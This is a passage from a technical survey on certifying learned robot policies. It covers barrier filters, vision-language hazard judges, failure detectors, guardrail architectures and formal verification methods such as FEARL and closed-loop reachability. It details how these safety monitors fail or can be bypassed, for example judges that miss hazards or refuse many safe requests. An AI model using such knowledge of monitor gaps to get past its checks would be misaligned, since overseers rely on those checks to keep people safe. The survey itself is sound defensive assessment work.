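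The filter also needs the person's speed, and must assume a value if it can't measure one. With an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the robot may stand still only if h is at least 1.6, so it would back away from anybody within 2.1 metres. It could approach at full speed only from 3.1 metres or more. These distances are similar to the scanner's 2.34 metres. The filter allows a closer approach largely because it uses a measurement of the person's movement. A company that wants to rely on that closer approach in its risk assessment has to provide evidence for the measurement as well as the formula.

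The robot's braking ability limits the choice of rate constant. With a constant of 10 per second, the robot could keep driving at 1 metre per second until it was 60 centimetres from the person, which leaves 10 centimetres before it reaches the 50-centimetre minimum. It needs 15 centimetres to stop, so it would end up 45 centimetres away. With a constant of 1 per second, a robot that starts 1.2 metres away at the permitted speed of 0.7 metres per second never has to brake harder than 0.7 metres per second squared, which is well within its ability. But if someone suddenly appears at that distance while the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, it cannot slow to the permitted speed instantly.

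An assessor should also check what the filter does when no command satisfies the constraint. The standard formula in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes a slack variable, which lets the filter break the constraint in that case. This keeps the software running, but the constraint is no longer a guarantee. *LIBERO-Safety* also applies the filter to a whole chunk of actions, because VLAs plan movements in chunks and changing single actions can spoil the movement.

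### Filters on real policies

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety layer called ATACOM to Octo, a general-purpose robot policy. The layer needs the robot's state s and a model of its motion of the form ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)a, in which the action a enters linearly. Someone must also write each safety condition as a smooth function that must not exceed zero. ATACOM treats the permitted configurations as a surface and converts every action into a movement along it, so the robot does not leave the permitted region.

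Tölle and colleagues tested the layer on a physical robot playing air hockey. The arm had to keep its tool on the table's surface, avoid hitting the table and stay within its joint limits. With the layer, Octo met these constraints at every stage of training tested and scored more often. Without it, Octo violated them badly, and the violations grew with further training even though all its demonstrations were safe. An assessor should therefore not accept safe training data as evidence that the resulting policy is safe.

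Air hockey suits this method unusually well because the table is fixed in a known position and the constraints can be written down in advance. At a workbench, people and tools move, so the filter must first detect them. Tölle and colleagues acknowledge that formulating every constraint for a scene can be demanding.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a barrier filter in less favourable conditions. At the start of each task, a vision-language model names the object to avoid and a detector locates it. Software encloses the object in an ellipsoid and tracks its movement in the camera image. Five more ellipsoids represent the gripper, wrist and forearm. In simulation, the object was disturbed in 27.27% of runs with the filter, down from 65.62% without it. On a physical arm, contacts fell from 11 in 16 runs to 3 in 16.

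The remaining collisions show how much the filter depends on its assumptions. In one simulated condition, the arm still disturbed the object in 18.43% of runs even though the filter received the object's exact shape and movement, so better cameras alone would not have solved the problem. The filter doesn't cover the elbow or upper arm, and it approximates how the links move. When the inequalities have no solution, it carries out the VLA's original command. In six of 624 runs, the vision-language model named the wrong object, and the filter protected that object instead. Agarwal accordingly presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

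With stationary objects, using the filter to guard the whole forearm also raised the share of runs that were safe but unfinished from 1.50% to 21.94%. Many of these runs would otherwise have ended in collisions, so the overall success rate hardly changed. Still, users may be tempted to disable the filter if the robot never finishes its task.

Some hazards are hard to express as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses a filter learned from camera images to stop a robot from spilling the contents of a bag. One version prevented the spill but also kept the robot from lifting the bag. Such a filter can cover hazards that nobody can write as a formula, but it lacks the main advantage of the air-hockey layer because the assessor must examine a second learned model.

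### Judging whether an instruction is dangerous

None of these distance filters would stop the bench robot from offering a knife blade-first, so researchers have tried placing a vision-language model in front of the policy as a judge. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) carefully tests this approach with paired safe and unsafe versions of the same task. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the unsafe one. The layout and required movements match, so a policy that can do one should be able to do the other. The set has 51 dangerous scenarios in seven categories, including fire, chemicals, electricity and injury to people.

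Pairing safe and unsafe tasks solves a common problem in safety tests, where a clumsy policy can look safe because it fails at dangerous tasks too. Chen and colleagues also record whether the robot begins the task and whether it reaches a point where harm is imminent. After training on safe demonstrations alone, the policy π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones in simulation. It reached the point of imminent harm in 61% of the unsafe runs, so the 33% completion rate partly reflects dropped objects and missed targets. All four policies in the study became more dangerous on the unsafe tasks as they got better at the safe ones.

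The judge receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action. If it classifies the action as unsafe, the robot holds still. The table gives the results for two judges.

| Judge | Input | Unsafe scenes caught | Safe scenes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image and text | 86.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text only | 100% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image only | 100% | 100% |
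| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 83.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text only | 91.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image only | 24.2% | 12.6% |

The results in the first row come from tests with equal numbers of safe and unsafe scenes. Suppose that at a real bench only one request in 1,000 is unsafe. Out of 100,000 requests, the judge would catch about 87 of the 100 unsafe ones, but it would also refuse 14,985 (15%) of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 87 of its roughly 15,072 refusals, or 0.6%, would be correct. At 200 requests a day, the robot would wrongly refuse about 30 times a day, correctly refuse about once every six days, and let an unsafe request through about every five or six weeks.

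People who see 170 wrong refusals for every correct one will soon try to bypass the judge. Half of the refusals would be correct only if the judge refused about one safe request in 1,150. A company should therefore estimate how common unsafe requests are in its workplace before accepting figures from a balanced test.

The average also hides differences between hazard categories. With both image and text, the larger judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but it caught no property hazards, such as throwing away a valuable ring. Its false refusals were also concentrated in certain categories, reaching 33% of safe scenes in the fire category. If the hazard analysis identifies a particular danger, the assessor needs the result for that danger.

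For the knife, the image-only results are the most worrying. Both judges got much of their information from the words, but "Bring me the utility knife" is the same sentence whether the robot then offers the handle or the blade, so the judge would have to see the difference in the image. With images alone, the larger judge caught fewer than a quarter of unsafe scenes, and the smaller one called everything unsafe. The larger judge also took about three seconds per answer, which is acceptable before the robot leaves the store but too slow to check the turn of a wrist during the handover.

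Better models may improve these figures, but they cannot recover information that the camera does not capture. Wan and colleagues prove that if two situations look identical to the gate but require different decisions, its risk of admitting a dangerous action and its rate of failing to admit a useful one must add up to at least 1. For example, if the gripper hides whether a blade is open, a gate that admits no more than 1% of open blades can admit no more than 1% of closed ones. A second camera angle would help here.

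*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) instead lets the operator write a constraint in ordinary language. A learned critic estimates whether the next action satisfies the constraint. If the critic estimates that it doesn't, the filter switches to another learned policy trained for safety. An operator could easily add a rule about blades, but the critic and the fallback policy would both have to interpret it correctly, and neither is the verified controller that Simplex requires.

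### Monitors that predict failure

A monitor can also watch for signs that the policy is failing. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on successful and failed runs to output a failure score from the last layer of a VLA. The evaluation metric, ROC-AUC, is the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50. The two versions of the detector averaged 77 and 78 on unseen simulated tasks, but no method in the comparison exceeded 64 on unseen tasks with a real robot.

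The detector adds less than a millisecond of computing time. Its alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses earlier successful runs to limit false alarms. If the developer sets the limit at 5%, no more than 5% of successful runs should trigger the alarm. The method does not limit how many failures the detector misses. It also assumes that new runs resemble the earlier ones, and on three of the five benchmarks in *SAFE*, the detector exceeded the false-alarm limit on unseen tasks.

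For a certifier, the definition of failure is a bigger limitation. The detector was trained to predict whether the robot would complete its task. If the bench robot delivers a knife blade-first, it has completed its task, so the detector is not trained to raise an alarm. Its use of the policy's internal features is also a weakness, because if the vision encoder barely registers a dark glove, those features give the detector little information about it.

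*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each chunk of actions before the robot executes it. The checking model wrongly passed 2.0% of invalid chunks in a test set and wrongly rejected 4.9% of valid ones. In simulated tasks, it raised the average success rate from 30.79% to 37.62%. Choosing randomly among several candidates brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from the checking and not just from having more attempts. Each check took 183.9 milliseconds on average.

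This design is useful for performance but unsuitable as a safety function. The model learned what counts as valid from another network's estimate of how well an action would turn out, with penalties for collisions and dropped objects. It does not check the first 20 steps of a task. After a rejection, the policy can try again, up to five candidates in total. If all five were invalid and the model had an independent 2% chance of passing each one, the chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If the model rejects all five, the robot executes the one with the best score, whereas a safety gate would have to switch to a fallback.

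### The case for modular guardrails

Kim and colleagues argue that robots using large pretrained models in open environments need separate guardrails. Real-world data contains few catastrophes, they say, so training covers the worst cases least. Even a well-trained model can encounter a situation unlike its training data, and without a separate guardrail, nothing stops its mistake from reaching the motors. Safety add-ons that handle only one kind of danger don't protect against the others.

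One proposal adds two gates that the policy cannot bypass. A decision gate checks plans for dangerous meaning, and an action gate checks each movement for physical danger. The gates should share no weights or training objectives with the policy, and as little training data as possible. Engineers could then test and replace each gate separately.

The argument for keeping safety functions outside the learned policy is strong for physical hazards. The air-hockey experiment is a small example: Octo broke the limits even after learning from safe demonstrations, and the external layer enforced them. But the action gate works so well there because its task is easy to specify. The decision gate would very probably be another learned model, so it can be wrong even if the policy cannot bypass it.

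Kim and colleagues recognise that models from different companies may share training data and design choices, so they can fail in the same situations. Large models may also take too long to answer, in which case the action gate would have to slow the robot while it waits for them. A safeguard can also be necessary without being sufficient, and nobody has yet shown that a gate is reliable enough for a safety function that covers semantic hazards.

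### The case for safety inside the policy

Training can address hazards that no distance filter covers. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the robot begins a dangerous task and then returns to a safe position. In tests on a physical arm, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous objects, π0 completed 198 of 500 unsafe tasks after ordinary training. With the added demonstrations, it completed two of 500, while its success on safe tasks stayed about the same. None of the external judges they tested performed nearly as well, although the judges were tested on different scenes.

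A trained policy can also plan around a danger from the start. A filter changes the command after the policy has chosen it, and Agarwal points out that the policy does not account for the correction until it computes its next chunk of actions. The policy may keep steering towards the same obstacle while the filter keeps pushing it away.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a critic to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. Training rewards only the task when the robot can stay safe, and only the return to safety when it can't. The usual method, which this is meant to improve on, adds a penalty for dangerous behaviour to the task reward. Such a penalty limits the average amount of danger, so a policy can meet the target and still cause a rare, serious accident. Across five environments, the new method reduced the measured safety cost by 57% on average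 compared with SafeVLA, an earlier penalty-based method, and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

The finished policy runs without a shield, but 43% of the earlier cost remains, and Tayal and Nambi claim no guarantee because the critic learns from limited data. The critic's safety labels come from a vision-language model that rates images, so training may never include a danger that the model misses. A barrier filter can prevent violations even by a badly trained policy, but only while all its assumptions hold: a safe starting position, exact measurements, an accurate model of the motion and a permitted command that the robot can carry out. Training alone gives no such guarantee under any conditions. *VLSA* (2025) likewise criticises safety training in general for leaving behaviour dependent on the model's probabilistic outputs, without a mechanism to enforce a boundary while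 the robot is running.

Training also poses a practical problem because, according to Li and colleagues, feedback from physical trials is expensive and unsafe exploration by a robot has consequences that bad text does not. Developers therefore rely on simulations and harmless substitutes. The refusals in the HazardArena experiments were also weakest where safe and unsafe tasks looked most alike. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated on tasks such as handing objects to a baby, where the danger depends on which object the robot holds. A knife with its handle forward and one with its blade forward are another such pair.

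Combining refusal training with a judge is sensible, but the benefit depends on whether the trained policy and the judge fail in the same scenes. After the refusal training, π0 still completed 4% of unsafe tasks in simulation. If a judge independently missed 13.3% of those, the combined rate would fall to about 0.5%, but if both failed in the same scenes, it would stay at 4%. A company that multiplies the two figures has to show that the errors are independent, just as it would for two redundant channels in a protective stop.

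### When stopping is not safe

Most of these designs stop the robot if everything else fails, which is usually right for an arm bolted to the floor. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in mid-air. Their action gate instead enforces a larger distance, for example 1.0 metre rather than 0.3, and the robot slows down and takes the pan further away. The robot stops only if it cannot maintain that distance.

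At the bench, the equivalent is a robot that stops with an open blade pointing at someone. The company could reduce this risk by having the robot keep the blade turned towards itself from the moment it picks up the knife, so that the blade is in a safer position whenever the robot stops. The assessor can check this by asking what would happen if the robot stopped at each stage of the task.

Balancing humanoids are harder to stop safely because they fall when a stop cuts the power. Braking first helps only if the robot reaches a stable posture before the power goes off. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above limp ankles, a small lean doubles roughly every 0.2 seconds. A vision-language judge that needs three seconds is too slow to help, and even the 184-millisecond check in Pre-VLA takes almost as long as one doubling.

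The fallback therefore has to be a working balance controller that can bring the robot to a crouch or onto a support. It needs power, motors, joint sensors and a tilt measurement, which all become part of the safety function. The certifier can no longer treat loss of power as the safe outcome of a fault. If a learned policy also handles balancing, the robot needs a separate balance controller that can take over from whatever posture the policy leaves it in.

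The issue is urgent because manufacturers are not waiting for the standards. *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) cites a Counterpoint Research projection that more than 50,000 humanoids will ship in 2026. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, combines AI with an independent safety control system and a skin that senses force, contact and proximity. It plans first tests in a shipyard in early 2027. An independent controller addresses the need to separate safety functions from the learned policy, but an assessor would still have to establish the postures and speeds from which it can prevent a fall.

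### Allocating the functions at the bench

The bench robot stands on wheels, so the company can use an ordinary stop for collisions. The knife and the instructions are harder to decide on. A cautious company would divide the safety functions between the learned policy and separate systems as follows.

| Requirement | Counted as protection | Added without being counted |
|---|---|---|
| The wheels stop before the robot reaches a person | Scanner, safety controller and drives | A filter that slows the robot earlier |
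| The arm presses on nobody harder than a set limit | Rated limits on speed and force | Training in gentle movement and a failure detector |
| No exposed blade points at a person within reach | A closed holder with a rated switch | Handle-first training and a judge |
| The robot brings only permitted tools | A store that contains nothing else | Refusal training and a judge |

The filter in the first row should act before the scanner. If it uses h = d − 2.34 metres, the robot starts slowing down 3.34 metres from a person who is standing still and rarely triggers the protective stop. Fewer stops mean less wear on the relays. If the filter is wrong, the scanner's protection is still in place.

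The permitted-tools requirement shows the advantage of moving a decision out of the network. The company could rely on the VLA to refuse any tool not on the list, or put a judge in front of it. Removing those tools from the store is more effective and requires less evidence, although somebody must keep them out and the robot must be unable to reach tools elsewhere.

A closed holder does the same for the blade. But if the company wants the robot to hand over open knives, it has no rated device to rely on and needs evidence that the policy itself keeps the blade away from people.

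## Proving properties of the policy, in part and end to end

A mathematical proof would be the strongest evidence about a policy, because it covers every input in a stated set rather than just a sample. Formal verification, which produces such proofs, works well for small networks with a few meaningful inputs. Large or camera-based policies are much harder to verify, so researchers have tried giving the final decision to a small network, or replacing the camera with a model that a verifier can analyse.

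### The verification question

A verifier needs a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The question is whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write it like this:

∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

The question is whether some input x meets the condition P and makes the network N produce an output that meets the condition Q. Q describes unwanted behaviour, so the engineer hopes the answer is no. For example, suppose a small network sets the bench robot's wheel speed from the measured distance to a person. P could be "the distance is below 0.5 metres" and Q could be "the forward speed is above zero".

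If the answer is no, the verifier has proved the property. If it is yes, the verifier returns a counterexample, an input that violates the property, which developers can use in further training. The verifier may also run out of time or memory and leave the property undecided. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, which only searches for counterexamples. Falsification is a good way to find faults, but failing to find any does not prove that the property holds.

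### Bounds and branching

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how a verifier works:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a common element of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.6.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property, even though the property is true. The two differences are opposites, so only one ReLU can be positive at a time, and y equals the gap between the inputs, which is at most 1. The interval method misses this because it bounds each neuron separately.

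The verifier can now branch, or divide the problem into cases. If x₁ is between 0 and 0.5, the first ReLU is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1. If x₁ is between 0.5 and 1, the first is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5. In both cases y ≤ 1.5, which proves the property. Dividing x₁ into n equal pieces gives a bound of 1 + 1/n, so proving that y ≤ 1.01 takes 100 pieces.

Branching on the neurons works better here. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is zero and the same bound follows, so two cases are enough to find the exact maximum. But a network with k neurons that could be on or off can need up to 2ᵏ cases, which for 64 neurons is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The number of boxes also grows quickly when branching on inputs. Halving the range of each of 11 distance readings gives 2,048 boxes, and halving the range of each colour value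 in an OpenVLA image gives a number of boxes with more than 45,000 digits.

The general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds than intervals, such as straight lines above and below each neuron's activation function, which preserve some of the relationships between neurons' values. They split the problem into cases only where those bounds are still too loose.

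### Which networks verifiers can handle

The best measure of progress is an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Participants vote on which problems enter the main track, so the same rate can't be assumed for an arbitrary network from a robot maker. The table gives three of the benchmarks.

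| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule over ranges of five flight variables |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label of a 32 by 32 pixel image survives tiny changes to every pixel |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to one pixel, several pixels or the whole image |

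OpenVLA is about 50 times larger than VGG16 and about 100,000 times larger than the vision transformers, which are closer to a VLA in design. Size is only part of the problem. To make the transformers verifiable at all, their designers used few layers and replaced the usual normalisation step. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that this step divides by a number that depends on the input, and that verifiers bound such divisions loosely. The simplified transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A proof for a policy like π0.7 would also have to cover every set of random numbers from which the action head can start.

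An assessor who receives a proof should ask which tool produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. An unfinished tool did so 955 times and the winner once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

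Many verifiers also use exact arithmetic in their proofs, but a robot's computer rounds numbers, which can change the answer when a property only just holds or fails. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version and ran the reference calculations on a processor of a stated type to make borderline results reproducible. A robot maker can instead prove the property with a margin, but must then show that the margin exceeds the rounding error on the robot's own computer.

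### FEARL's small safety module

If a policy is too large to verify, developers can let a small network choose the final action. In June 2026 Corsi and colleagues presented FEARL, which divides a policy into two parts. A large controller processes the image and the instruction and outputs a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 neurons each, receives this vector and readings from a dedicated safety sensor, and chooses the action.

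The limits on the context vector make the proof possible. The verifier checks the safety module for every context value between −1 and 1, including values the controller never produces. Wherever the module is certified, a controller that misreads the scene can send the robot to the wrong place but cannot make it choose a forbidden action. Developers could retrain the controller without repeating the proof if they left the safety module unchanged.

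Corsi and colleagues tested the design in simulation on a simple two-dimensional task, an indoor wheeled robot and an outdoor robot dog. The indoor robot has 11 laser distance readings and can turn left, turn right or drive forward for a quarter of a second at a time. Five rules forbid certain actions near obstacles. For example, if the three leftmost readings are all below 0.2 metres, the robot must not turn left or drive forward.

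The verifier, ε-ProVe, divides the module's input space into boxes and certifies those in which it finds no rule violations. It relies on random samples, so its certificate is statistical, unlike the proof that y ≤ 1.5. With 99.99% confidence, violations should occupy at most 0.5% of the certified volume. The computation was done before the robot ran and took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. At run time, actions from certified inputs go straight to the motors. For all other inputs, a shield checks the action and replaces it if a rule forbids it.

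| Task | Certified volume | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional task | 99.4% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% and 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, VLA as controller | 91.2% | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% and 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor robot dog | 82.7% | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% and 0% | 0.74% |

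The VLA row matters most for certifying VLAs. Its controller is SmolVLA, a small public model, with an adapter that compresses the model's internal features into 16 numbers. The shield removed all violations, but success fell by 12 percentage points. Corsi and colleagues describe the losses from shielding as small, which is fair for every row except this one.

They also expect the shield to disrupt a policy less when the certified volume is larger. The VLA version has a larger certified volume than the custom controller, yet the shield replaced its actions nine times as often, probably because the VLA version spends more of its time in the uncertified part. The paper's limit on lost performance is too loose to be useful. With 500 steps per run, 8.8% of the volume uncertified and visits spread evenly across the volume, it permits a loss 44 times the highest possible score.

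The physical trial used a different policy, which navigated using a written instruction and local sensor readings, without an overhead picture. The verifier certified 77.1% of the safety module's input volume, at a confidence level lowered to 97.6% to save computing time. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times and never collided. Without the shield, it also reached its goal 11 times but collided in five runs. The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, far more than in any simulation. The comparison is encouraging, but 18 runs are too few to establish a low collision rate.

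### What the guarantee allows

Corsi and colleagues prove a limit on how often the shielded policy breaks a rule:

violation rate ≤ ρ × d × V

V is the certified volume, and ρ is the share of it that the verifier may have certified wrongly. The factor d is the highest density of the robot's visits anywhere in the input space, divided by the density they would have if spread evenly. If the visits are even, d is 1.

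For the indoor robot with the custom controller, the limit is then 0.005 × 1 × 0.789, or 0.39% of steps. At four steps a second, the robot takes 14,400 steps an hour, so the guarantee permits about 57 violations an hour, which no assessor would accept for a protective stop.

In practice, the robot does not visit the input space evenly. If it spent all its time in a tenth of the space, d would be at least 10 and the limit would rise to about 570 violations an hour. If d exceeds about 253, the formula allows a violation at every step. The custom controller's context vector contains three numbers that identify the target, with 1 for the chosen target and 0 for the others. If the controller outputs exactly these values, its visits occupy no volume in the input space, so d has no finite value and the formula provides no guarantee.

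The zeros in the results table were observed in test runs, not derived from this formula. Over 100 runs of up to 500 steps each, the formula with even visits would have permitted nearly 200 violations, and the robot had none. In the two-dimensional task, the policy had no violations even without the shield, yet the shield replaced some of its actions. The table therefore appears to count collisions and departures from the permitted area, while the formula counts broken rules.

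Certified volume can overstate the indoor robot's safety, because a rule applies only when all the readings it names are below 0.2 metres. If readings are spread evenly between 0 and 3 metres, at least one rule applies in only about 1% of the total volume, and no action is forbidden in the rest. A module that broke the rules in half of the cases where they apply would do so in about 0.5% of the total volume, which is as much as the verifier tolerates in the certified part. An assessor should ask for the certified share of the inputs to which a rule applies.

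The rules also leave gaps that no verifier would report:

- They govern one step at a time. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in one step, twice the distance at which the rules begin to apply.
- The readings are 18 degrees apart, and each rule requires two or three neighbouring ones to be low. A chair leg that only one beam hits triggers no rule.
- With obstacles close on both sides, the rules together forbid all three actions, and the robot has no action for stopping.
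- On the physical robot, software replaces a missing reading with 3 metres, so a surface that returns no signal counts as open space.

An engineer could correct all of these. FEARL's main contribution is an interface where someone can write a requirement, which a VLA otherwise lacks. At the bench, the safety module could reduce how often the scanner has to stop the robot. It would not help with the knife, because Corsi and colleagues limit their rules to what a simple sensor can measure.

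### Contracts between modules

FEARL's proof assumes nothing about the controller except the range of its outputs. Most modules need stronger assumptions. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each module has a contract that states the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. The engineer checks each module against its own contract, then checks that each guarantee satisfies the next module's assumptions. The guarantee that the modular robot stays 35 centimetres from a person who stands still relies on this kind of argument.

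The proof must also account for feedback, because the robot's movement changes the next picture it receives. It therefore uses induction over time steps. The assumptions must hold at the start, and if they hold at one step, the guarantees must ensure that they hold at the next.

Contracts can greatly reduce the work of verification. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, verified a simulated car that steers by laser readings around any track built from five kinds of segment. Almost ten million different tracks can be built from ten segments, but proofs for each kind of segment and for the transitions between them cover all of these and longer tracks.

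The physics and the network can also have separate proofs. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network from the safety property of the whole machine. A neural network verifier checks the network against this specification. The engineer then uses a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to show that any network meeting the specification makes the whole machine safe. After retraining the network, the engineer needs to repeat only the network's part of the proof.

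*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes contracts between perception, reasoning and control for robots that use large pretrained models. These contracts require explicit interfaces between those functions.

Software might be able to find the missing contracts inside a VLA without anyone understanding them. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues divide a single network into pieces and use software to compute and refine the assumptions between them. Verifying smaller pieces helps because a verifier's memory use grows with the depth of the network. For the connector, such an assumption would be a set of permitted output values that had no meaning an engineer could review. It would be useful only as a step towards proving some property of the whole policy, which a person would still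 have to state.

### Perception contracts

A contract is easier to write for a neural network that estimates something measurable from camera images, such as the distance to a person. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a perception contract as a function that takes the true state of the world and returns the set of estimates the network may output. The contract must meet two conditions. Conformance means that the network's estimate always falls within this set, in every environment the contract covers. Correctness means that the machine stays safe whichever estimate in the set it receives.

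Suppose the bench robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. In each step it drives forward 10 centimetres if the estimated distance is at least 0.75 metres, and otherwise it stays still. Ignoring braking, if the estimate can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, the robot moves only when the true distance is at least 0.65 metres, and ends up at least 0.55 metres away. With an error of 20 centimetres, it could end up 0.45 metres away. The robot stays safe as long as the error is at most 15 centimetres.

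This calculation derives a requirement for the camera network from the safety of the whole robot, which answers the complaint that learned perception has no specification. Correctness can be proved rigorously, but conformance is much harder to show because the error must stay below 15 centimetres in every permitted kind of light, clothing and posture. According to Miao and colleagues, researchers check conformance empirically, using recorded inputs and outputs.

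Miao and colleagues also use contracts while the machine is running. Their software works backwards from the network's estimate to all the true states that could have produced it, then acts as if the most dangerous one were true. They tested this on simulated cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system had been unsafe, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 to failures of conformance, in which the set of possible states that another neural network had learned from data was wrong.

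Conformance can also be probabilistic. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models the complete vision-based system with ranges of probabilities instead of fixed error limits, and validates the model in the environment where the system will work. An assessor would learn how likely the system is to be safe, with a stated confidence level. This suits a camera better than an absolute error limit, but the validation must be repeated when the robot moves to a new workplace.

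None of this applies directly to a VLA that turns images into movements without first estimating a distance. There is no estimate to compare with the true distance, so only the relation between the scene and the movement can be verified.

### Closing the loop through a camera

Proving something about that relation requires a formula for the camera image, and no such formula exists. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to generate the camera image for any given state, such as a car's distance from an obstacle. The verifier can then analyse the image generator, the policy and the laws of motion as one system.

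This analysis, called closed-loop reachability, starts with a box of possible states and computes bounds on the images the generator could draw, the actions the policy could choose and the states that could follow. The bounds on those states form the starting box for the next step. If no box contains a forbidden state, every starting point in the first box is safe. However, each box is slightly too large, and the excess accumulates, so after many steps the box may be too large to prove anything.

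Early image generators made this worse. They varied their pictures with random noise that had no physical meaning, so the verifier had to allow a wide range of it. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the noise and drew exactly one 96-by-96-pixel image for each state. On four simulated tasks, this narrowed the computed range of safety margins by a factor of 1.9 to 69.

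Geng and colleagues also measured how much computing time tighter bounds require. Plain intervals took about a tenth of a second per starting box but gave ranges up to 53 times wider than those from their standard method, which took one to two seconds. A tighter method took 53 to 70 times longer than the standard one. They then improved the branching by splitting each box with loose bounds along the variable that most changes the policy's actions. For a cart balancing a pole, this reduced the share of starting states left undecided from 21.88% to 8.18% in the same computing time. The proof covers 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds for the cart.

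With one image per state, the proof ignores changes in lighting. Akinwande and colleagues represent such changes with a few physically meaningful numbers, each with a stated range, so the certifier can see which conditions a proof covers. In their hardest test, a simulated car must brake for a stationary obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells.

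| Images | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier noise-based generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour, new generator | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

The greyscale result is a major advance over the best earlier method, which had left 38% of the cells undecided. Much of the gain came from working backwards from the crash to the states that could lead to it. Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones the verifier had not yet reached, and a complete run might take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

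The model car can slow by at most 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. From just under a third of all starting states, no controller could stop it in time, so the large number of unsafe cells does not mean the policy is bad. The certifier can also use a proof of this kind to set limits of use, such as a maximum speed for a given viewing distance.

The colour result depends on a simple network for estimating distance. The proofs became much slower when Akinwande and colleagues used attention, which transformers, and therefore VLAs, rely on. In about 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells for the simple network, 55 for an attention network of similar size and 10 for a larger one. The larger attention network was more than twice as accurate. A developer who chooses the network that is easiest to verify may therefore get a robot that estimates distance less accurately.

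The car's state is also only two numbers, distance and speed. Describing the bench robot's base, arm and one nearby person would take at least a dozen, and dividing the range of each into ten would give a trillion cells. At the greyscale car's average GPU time per cell, verifying them would take about 100 billion GPU-hours. Smarter branching would reduce that, but verification would be practical only if the reduction were many orders of magnitude.

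### Why "for all images" is hard to specify

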